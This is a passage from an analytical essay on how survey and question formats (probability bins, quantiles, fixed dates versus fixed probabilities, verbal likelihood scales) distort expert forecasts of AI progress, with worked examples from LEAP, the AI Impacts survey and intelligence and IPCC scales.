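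Bins can also be in the wrong place. Eyting and Schmidt give the example of a worker who expects a raise of more than 12% when the top bin is "over 12%". The worker puts all of the probability in that bin, and the answer doesn't show whether the worker expects 13% or 50%. In AI forecasting, a January 2026 question about the year-end record for METR's time horizon could easily have had "over 12 hours" as its top bin. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, so Cotra would have put more than 80% of the probability in that bin.

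### The pull towards equal shares

Even well-placed bins influence the answers. Someone who knows nothing about a question with four possible answers would naturally start by giving each one 25%. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people who do know something also tend to start from equal shares and then adjust too little. The probability that an expert gives to an event therefore depends on how the organisers have divided up the possibilities, which is called partition dependence.

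A simple model, close to the one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treats each stated probability as a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal share:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Here n is the number of bins and w is the strength of the pull. An event that covers k bins gets k equal shares, so its last term is w × (k/n).

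Suppose A answers at the end of 2026, 48 months before the end of 2030, and w is 20% (an illustrative figure). The organisers first offer four bins: 2027, 2028, 2029–2030 and "after 2030". A believes that "after 2030" has a 5% chance, but states 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

The organisers then want more detail about late arrival, so they split "after 2030" into 2031–2035, 2036–2040 and "after 2040 or never". Three of the six bins now fall after 2030, and A's answers for those three add up to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. If the organisers had split 2027 and 2028 into quarters instead, there would have been ten bins, and A would have given 6% to "after 2030".

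| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's real belief | 27% | 42% | 26% | 5% |
| Stated, with four bins | 27% | 39% | 26% | 9% |
| Stated, with "after 2030" split in three | 25% | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| Stated, with 2027 and 2028 split into quarters | 30% | 42% | 23% | 6% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.) A learned nothing between these versions, yet the stated chance of a pass after 2030 ranges from 6% to 14%. Small probabilities change the most: the 5% nearly triples in one version, while the 42% never moves by more than about five points. Anyone who gives a rare outcome several bins because they want to know about it is likely to inflate its probability.

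Fox and Clemen found partition dependence in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis, who elicit probabilities professionally, showed it. AI specialists should therefore be less prone to it than students on questions they know well, but they may not have much of an advantage on questions about the state of the world in 2036.

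The wording of a question alone can set how many cases people divide the probability among. Asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week suggests two cases, and asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that answers moved towards one half with the first wording and one seventh with the second. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reported that the effect persists when people can give a lower and an upper probability.

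Organisers can at least measure the pull by giving half the panel one set of bins and half another. Suppose the four-bin group averages 9% for "after 2030" and the six-bin group averages 14%. Under the model, w is 20%, because the answers rose by 5 points when the equal share for that period rose by 25. Removing the pull from the 9% gives (9 − 5)/0.8 = 5%, which is A's real belief. Real panels are noisier than this, and w may differ between people and between questions, but a large gap between the two groups would be a clear warning of the pull.

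### The same people, both formats

Quantiles avoid preset boundaries, but the expert has to understand what a 5th percentile is. The largest direct comparison of the two formats is *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, which Zhu, Petrov and colleagues presented in 2024. They recruited 1,147 people online, aged 17 to 84, for a series of seven surveys, five of which were mainly forecasting questions.

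In one question, people forecast what the US dollar would be worth in Russian roubles on May 31, 2024. In the quantile version, they gave five values, for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the bin version, they spread 100% over five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". The questions came in five sets of six (though the revised preprint counts 36 questions in all). Each person answered two sets in the first forecasting survey, the other three in between, and the original two again in the last survey with the formats swapped.

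The researchers wanted to know how well each format separates good forecasters from bad ones. One measure is internal consistency, which is high when people who do well on some questions in a set also do well on the others. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is near 0 when scores on different questions are unrelated and near 1 when they rank people almost the same way.

| Question set | Quantiles, first survey | Quantiles, last survey | Bins, first survey | Bins, last survey |
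|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .66 | .73 | .06 | .11 |
| 2 | .54 | .68 | .45 | .55 |
| 3 | .60 | .66 | .50 | .53 |
| 4 | .71 | .66 | .25 | .20 |
| 5 | .66 | .76 | .42 | .56 |

Quantiles did better than bins on every set in both surveys, with a median alpha of .66 compared with about .44. Alpha rises with the number of questions. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, reaching .80 would take about 12 questions with quantiles and about 31 with bins, which is a big difference for a panel of busy experts.

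Quantile scores were also steadier over time. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins. The formats had been swapped, so each correlation is between scores on different questions and can't come from people repeating their old answers. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, and 17% for bins.

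Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasters to find out why. When an outcome landed about where forecasters expected it, good and poor forecasters got similar scores for bins. When it landed far away, only poor forecasters who had made an extreme prediction and been lucky got a perfect score. Bins also ignore where in a range the outcome falls. A's score for bins is the same whether a model passes the dangerous-capability test in month 13 or month 18, because both months are in the second year, but A's pinball loss is 4.6 for month 13 and 2.1 for month 18.

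People made more mistakes with quantiles, which was the format's one clear disadvantage. Some gave their five values in reverse order. Others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if they had been asked how likely each value was. But the comparison may understate the mistakes people made with bins. The survey told people that their probabilities had to add up to 100 and showed them the running total, so someone who misunderstood the bins could still submit a valid-looking answer without anyone noticing.

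This result may apply less to a survey of AI experts, because the participants were members of the public answering questions on various topics, and specialists would probably make fewer mistakes with percentiles. A more serious problem is that the two formats were scored differently. Quantiles were given an S-score, which depends on how far the outcome is from each stated value. Bins were given an ordinal Brier score, a squared penalty that grows as probability is placed further from the correct bin. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the question format. One could check by fitting a curve to each person's quantiles, calculating the probability of each bin from it, and scoring both formats by the same rule. Eyting and Schmidt did apply one rule to both formats, and neither was consistently better.

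Reliability is also different from accuracy. A panel whose quantiles are all too narrow could have a high alpha, because the least overconfident experts would score best on question after question. The experiment is good evidence that quantiles make it easier to spot the best forecasters, but it doesn't show that a given expert's forecast is closer to the truth as quantiles than as bins.

### Levels of harm in a study of 272 experts

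Bins are popular for questions about harm, where deaths, money and political damage don't share a unit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

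For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers chose this format because asking for a single level would have hidden how unsure each expert was.

On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no further steps against AI risks, and gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. Their estimates for the two leading risks fell to 12% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts, but the estimates for all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

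With five levels, an equal share is 20%. Nobody measured partition dependence in this study, but the 20% pull from the earlier example illustrates its possible effect. With that pull, an expert who sees no chance of catastrophe would still give it 4%. Removing the pull would leave the top figure almost unchanged, at 21.9%, because it is close to an equal share. It would lower 12% to 10%, 10% to 7.5% and 5% to about 1%. The order of the risks is therefore fairly reliable, as long as the pull is about equally strong for each. The finding that every risk has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is much less reliable, since the question's layout could account for most of that 5%.

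The levels also left out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. A pilot version started catastrophic losses at $10 billion, but some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. A loss could plausibly fall in this gap, since a harm that costs $12 billion a year adds up to $60 billion over the five years. An expert who expected such a loss had to count it as either severe or catastrophic, and the results don't show which.

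Some outcomes fit more than one level. An attack that killed 50 people and cost $200 billion would be substantial by its deaths and catastrophic by its cost. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe in each. Authoritarian lock-in, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

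An average also hides disagreement among the experts, who differed sharply on how much probability to put on catastrophe. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A mean of 21.5% could come from experts who all say about 20%, or from a few who say 80% and many who say 5%. A government might reasonably respond differently to these two cases.

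### LEAP's three scenarios

The LEAP question whose results the institute had to correct used detailed descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as its three bins. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario as "best matching" the state of AI, and the institute first reported these shares as probabilities. The average predicted share for the slow scenario was 28%.

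*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, the forum post that led to the correction, also objected that the bins left out the bottom of the range, which was its original complaint. Its author thought that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so a panelist who expected AI to stall had no suitable bin to choose, and everyone else might treat "slow" as a minimum and adjust upwards from it. The post also criticised the institute for presenting the results without the words "best matching", which matter because a world can match the slow scenario best and still fall far short of it.

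The author later made the argument about shares and probabilities, using the analogy of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely expects the answer to be close to 0% or 100%, not 51%.

Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, replied in the comments in a personal capacity. Murphy said that "best matching" was meant to cover outcomes slower than "slow" and faster than "rapid", and that the panelists could understand this. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that some people had even objected that the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy also argued that asking about the panel's future vote gave the institute a question it could score, and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes better. Murphy agreed to restore the missing qualifier but at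 that point still defended calling the results probabilities.

The volcano example is weaker than it looks because LEAP's squared-error score rewards reporting the mean, so the best answer for someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption is 51%. The expected share equals the probability when the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, but nobody expects AI experts to be unanimous.

Suppose one panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 16% if it doesn't. The share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 16% = 22.4%. A second panelist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Their expected share is also 22.4% (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 2%), even though they think rapid progress is three times as likely as the first panelist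 does.

The panelists may not have answered the question as written. One of them, who had cited the result in an argument on the forum, admitted misreading the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", which is accurate but of little use to a policymaker.

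The complaint about the floor has held up less well. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the software part of the slow scenario arrived more than four years early, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs and the estimate doesn't cover robots. A commenter who had recommended a grant to the institute argued that most panelists can't have thought "slow" a wildly high bar, because they gave it only 28%. The post's author correctly answered that the results of one version can't rule out an effect of its wording, because nobody knows what another version would have produced. A split panel could test for this effect by showing half the experts a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves, and checking whether the rest of the answers change.

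A small change would also have fixed the question about votes. The institute could have asked for the probability that "rapid" will get more votes than any other scenario. The answer would be a probability, and the institute could still score it in 2030.

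## Asking for a year or for a probability by a year

A fixed-probability question asks for a quantile, for example, "By what date does the chance of a pass reach 50%?" A fixed-value question gives the date and asks for the probability, for example, "What is the chance of a pass by the end of 2030?"

Both formats elicit points on the same curve. Let F(t) be an expert's probability of a pass within t months. In a fixed-value question, the expert gives F(t) for a specified t, while in a fixed-probability question, the expert gives the t at which F(t) equals a specified p. Expert A puts 69% on a pass within 24 months, so A should answer "24 months" when asked when the chance reaches 69%. If A says 30 months, at least one of the two answers misstates A's belief.

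The same check works between two groups of people if the analyst compares medians. The median dates of A, B and C are 18, 36 and 9 months, so the middle one is 18. If the organisers instead ask for the probability of a pass within 18 months, A's 50% is again in the middle, because B gives less and C gives more. The check doesn't work with averages. The three dates average 21 months, but the probabilities the experts would give for a pass within 21 months average about 58% rather than 50%.

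### A survey that split its respondents

The best-known test of whether the two formats produce matching answers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The organisers randomly gave half of the respondents fixed-probability questions and the rest fixed-value questions. The two halves should have held similar beliefs, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the format.

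One milestone in the survey was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023:

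| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who gave dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and did not reach 50% until year 40. They also reached a 10% chance later, after 10 years instead of 5. The 20-year gap between the formats at 50% is larger than the 13-year shift that attracted a lot of attention when the survey's published median for HLMI moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023.

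Answers about single occupations showed the same pattern. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-value group gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probability group put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier. AI has changed so much since 2023 that the medians now mainly show what researchers used to think, but the gap between the formats still matters to anyone writing a new survey.

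The direction of this gap is hard to explain. When people give quantiles, their ranges tend to be too narrow, which would make the 90% date too early. But it would also make the 10% date too late, and in the survey that date was earlier than the fixed-value answers imply. The pull towards equal shares, which for a yes-or-no question is a pull towards 50%, doesn't fit either. The fixed-probability group's dates imply roughly a 25% chance of HLMI within 10 years, so a pull towards 50% should have raised the fixed-value group's answer above that, but it was 10%.

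Another possibility is that people who have to name a date assume that the event will happen at some point. If someone thinks the event has a chance n of never happening, this assumption divides all their probabilities by (1 − n). The value of n would have to be 40% to turn a 30% chance within 20 years into 50%, and 60% to turn a 10% chance within 10 years into 25%. One person can't hold both values, and each seems high for a typical AI researcher, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

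The survey also doesn't show which format came closer to what people believed. The earlier dates look more accurate because AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected. That would favor any format that produced earlier dates, whether or not it measured beliefs well.

### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the milestone mattered even more than the format. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or soon after. With both formats combined, the 2023 survey's median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. There was a similar gap in 2016, when the medians were 45 years away for HLMI and about 120 years away for the automation of all jobs.

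The questions differed in their definitions, and only the HLMI question told people to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Some of the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would stop research, but this can account for very little of the gap. If it explained the whole gap, the chance of FAOL within 20 years would equal the chance of HLMI within 20 years multiplied by the chance of no disruption. The medians are 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, so respondents would have had to put the chance of disruption at 93%.

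A more promising explanation is that the FAOL group first answered questions about several specific occupations. Thinking about a surgeon or a truck driver may bring to mind jobs that will be hard to automate, and one such job is enough to delay FAOL. "Every task" is just as strict, but people may picture ordinary tasks when they read it. The survey can't separate the effect of the earlier questions from that of the word "occupation". Its organisers could do so by letting half of the FAOL group skip the questions about specific occupations.

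Readers of the results have mostly seen the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Reports on dangerous capabilities could easily favour one date in a similar way, for example if one question asked when AI could do "every step of a cyberattack" and another when it could "replace a team of attackers". Organisers who need a date for a particular capability threshold should use the threshold's exact wording, and ideally give half the panel a paraphrase to see how much the answers change.

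### Fitting a curve to three points

Each respondent gave three points, but the published medians come from whole curves. Analysts need the curves because they can't directly combine a set of dates with a set of probabilities. They also need them to compare survey rounds, since "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next. The survey's authors proceeded as follows:

1. They chose the gamma family of curves, which has two adjustable numbers.
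2. For each respondent, they found the gamma curve with the smallest total squared difference between the stated probabilities and the curve's probabilities.
3. They averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.
4. They reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two of a respondent's three points but were far from the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

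Squared differences allow this because they treat a miss of 10 percentage points the same everywhere on the scale. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, where p is a stated probability and p̂ is the curve's:

loss = −Σ [p × log(p̂) + (1 − p) × log(1 − p̂)]

If the fitted curve gives 99.98% where the forecast was 90%, the log loss is about 0.53 higher than for a perfect fit. Giving 60% where the forecast was 50% adds only 0.02. With squared differences, the two misses would add about the same amount. Fitting with the log loss therefore strongly discourages curves that miss the outer points. Adamczewski also tried a flexible family of curves that always passes through all three points.

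More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but using a different loss function or distribution family hardly changed the pooled curve. Most individual fits were acceptable, and the errors in the bad ones seem to have largely cancelled out, though Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. It would be risky to expect the same in a safety case with five experts, where one badly fitted curve is a fifth of the evidence.

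Adamczewski's own headline forecast is nevertheless very different: a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle date changed mainly because Adamczewski gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight in a single forecast. The pooling method also changed, from the mean to the median, but this mostly affects the spread. Merging the two sets of answers is debatable, because a government might care about only one of the milestones. The advice to report two points on the curve instead of one, and to show the disagreement, is easier to accept. On a quarter of the individual curves, the chance by 2048 was below 1%, and on another quarter it was above 60%.

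### When the answer may be "never"

Expert E thinks there is a 20% chance that no model will ever pass the dangerous-capability test. If a model does pass, E assigns the same probability to each date as A does. E's probability of a pass is therefore 0.8 × 69% = 55% within 24 months and 0.8 × 95% = 76% within 48 months, and it can't exceed 80% for any date.

E can still give a 5th percentile of about 6.5 months and a median of about 22 months. But E has no 95th percentile, because there is no date by which E is 95% sure of a pass. If the form requires one, E has to make up a number. Suppose E enters 48 months, which would be right if a pass were certain to happen eventually. The analyst will then record a 5% chance of no pass within four years, when E actually puts that chance at 24%. The error mostly affects later dates, so it matters less to a developer preparing for early arrival than to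 someone deciding whether an expensive safeguard will ever be needed.

In the 2023 survey, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, although the median was 70. A few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never". Such answers barely affect the median, which is another reason to use it.

Fixed-value questions avoid the problem. E can easily answer 55% for 24 months and 76% for 48 months. The remaining 24% combines "later" and "never", so the organisers need to ask for the chance of "never" separately if it matters.

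In spring 2026, LEAP asked about AGI in two steps, first for the chance of AGI before 2100 (the median answer was 80%) and then for the year, assuming that it arrives by then (2050). In its June summary, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), though the summary could be misread as giving a 50% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the panel's 50th and 75th percentiles. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as if they all came from one person. Two-step questions are a good solution if whoever writes the summary multiplies the two probabilities.

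### Newer surveys with both formats

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found much less disagreement between the formats. The survey, conducted in May 2024, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. Each person answered in one format. The team fitted curves to the answers, compared the median dates, and found no significant difference.

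The raw answers from the two formats are similar for early years but differ for later ones. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance by 2034, and the dates from researchers asked for years imply about 20% by then. For 2100, the first group gave 70%, while the second group gave 2100 as the year when the chance reaches 90%. A test of median dates can't detect this difference because it is mainly in the upper part of the curve.

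The missing "never" option is a likely cause here, as Dreksler and colleagues suggest. If the chance of "never" were about 22%, respondents who assumed the event would happen would give 90% instead of 70%. That 22% is plausible, because researchers who were asked directly for the chance of "never" gave a median of 10% and a mean of 29%. Members of the public gave a median of 25%. For at least half of them, therefore, no year was consistent with a 90% chance of the event, yet the median answer when they were asked for that year was 2075.

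LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked both how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of 2026 and when the record would reach 8 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 in April, which implies a doubling about every seven months. For the 8-hour question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so even if the experts meant January 2030, their answer implies only one doubling every 29 months.

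The experts may really have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027. Or "by the end of this year" may have made them think of the recent trend, while "in what year?" made them think of a comfortably distant date. Also asking for the expected record at the end of 2029 would have helped distinguish these explanations. If the question format explains the difference, then asking for a year doesn't always produce earlier forecasts, though it did for HLMI.

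### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems was a fixed-value question with three dates. The problems are seven famous challenges in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had a solution when the panel answered. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 277 experts took part in the survey between August 18 and September 15, 2025. They forecast whether AI would solve one of the remaining problems, or substantially help to solve it:

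| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presented an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the problems, found while working with the AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*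 (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

The mathematics is done, but the LEAP question may not resolve "yes" for 2027. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay institute that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. If people found it with AI, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have come about without it. The panel should find AI's part easy to judge, given the 17 million lines of Lean.

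It is less certain whether the Clay institute has issued the necessary report. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also says reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and defends the institute's unhurried evaluation of solutions. A lenient judge could count this statement as the report. A strict judge might wait for the institute to accept a proof, or even to award a prize. The prize rules require at least two years after publication, so on the strictest reading the earliest possible date is September 2028.

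This makes a large difference to the scores. Under the squared penalty, the median expert's 10% for 2027 receives a penalty of 0.81 if the answer is "yes" and 0.01 if it is "no". Many of the panelists with low forecasts had cited the two-year rule as a reason why 2027 and even 2030 were almost impossible, although the question never required a prize. Their forecasts were partly about an institution's procedures, and they could score very well despite having been wrong about AI. Others doubted that AI would have the capability. One quoted a June 2025 remark by the institute's president that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

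The panel was too pessimistic about the mathematics, but one event is weak evidence about its calibration. The three deadlines don't provide three separate tests, because a solution in 2026 settles all of them at once. The result is better evidence about individuals. About a tenth of the experts had given a solution by 2027 a probability of roughly 45% or more, which is at least about 4.5 times the probability given by someone who said 10%. Together with the panel's low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, the result adds to the suspicion that the typical expert underestimates how fast AI will progress.

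The panel's answers imply a median date of about 2038. If LEAP had asked only for that date, readers couldn't tell how much a solution in 2026 should surprise the panel. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asked for the date of a stricter milestone, in which an AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. But its 17 forecasters could spread their probability over the whole period and leave some of it beyond the last date. Their combined median was December 2035, and they put 26.5% before 2030 and 7.3% after 2070, which can include the chance that the milestone is never reached.

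## Verbal probability scales

A verbal probability scale is a list of words such as "likely", usually tied to numerical ranges. Without one, a writer and a reader can understand the same phrase in opposite ways. In 1961, President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favorable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, report that the general who wrote the phrase had expected people to read it as "not too good".

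### Three official scales

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which sets out seven probability bands, each with two interchangeable terms, such as "likely" and "probable". British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, whose current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has another set of seven terms, defined in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

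| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick (approximate) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
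| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The US bands share endpoints, so a probability of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The gaps between the UK bands total 30 percentage points. These gaps cause few problems if analysts estimate in multiples of 5%, because every multiple except 50% has a term. Expert A's forecast of a 50% chance that a model passes the dangerous-capability test within 18 months would therefore have no term in a UK assessment.

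The IPCC's terms overlap by design. A 95% probability is both "very likely" and "likely", since "likely" covers everything from 66% up. Authors are supposed to choose the most informative wording. A reader who doesn't know that the terms overlap may wonder whether "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. IPCC authors may also use three extra terms, including "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

The same probability can have a different name on each scale. Expert A put 42% on a pass in the second year, which is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The same term can also cover different probabilities. "Unlikely" includes a 15% chance on the IPCC scale, but on the US scale 15% is "very unlikely". Anyone who uses these terms in a report on AI therefore has to name the scale.

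### Likelihood, confidence and level

A likelihood word describes how probable something is, while a confidence word describes how good the basis for that judgement is. Friedman and colleagues point out that most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, with high confidence. An expert could also give a 50% chance of a pass within 18 months, but on almost no evidence.

All three bodies separate confidence from likelihood. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as High, Moderate or Low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The IPCC uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities.

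People still confuse probability with confidence. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It came with a guide to 14 likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence for it was weaker. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes similar complaints about the IPCC, whose authors also have separate terms for the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement.

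OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are ordinal levels, which rank capabilities without giving the distance between them. They do not express likelihood or confidence. A forecaster can need all three kinds of word at once, for example to say that a Critical model in some other field is unlikely by 2028 and that confidence in this forecast is low. "High" especially needs explaining, because it could describe a capability, a probability, a level of confidence or a level of risk.

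### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether people understand the IPCC's words as its authors intend. They showed 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. For each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words, another could open the official table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

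The researchers counted an answer as consistent if the participant's entire range lay inside the official one. For the four main terms, only 6.1% of ranges were consistent in the group without the table, and 13.5% in the group with it. The rates were lowest for "very likely", at 3.1% without the table and 6.0% with it.

This is a demanding test, since a person's lowest value for "very likely" had to be at least 90% to pass. The researchers also reworded some sentences to get enough negative terms, which made them hard to read. One began "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But awkward wording can't explain the poor result for "very likely", because those sentences were straightforward.

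*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey that found the same pattern, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words helped. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), average consistency was 27% for people with a link to the table and 40% for people who saw the range in brackets. People with the link used it only about one time in eight.

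Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US scale. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

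| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only printing the range in brackets within the sentence made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people given a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Even with the range in the sentence, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. Some of those readers may have been giving their own opinion of the event, or may not have believed the forecast.

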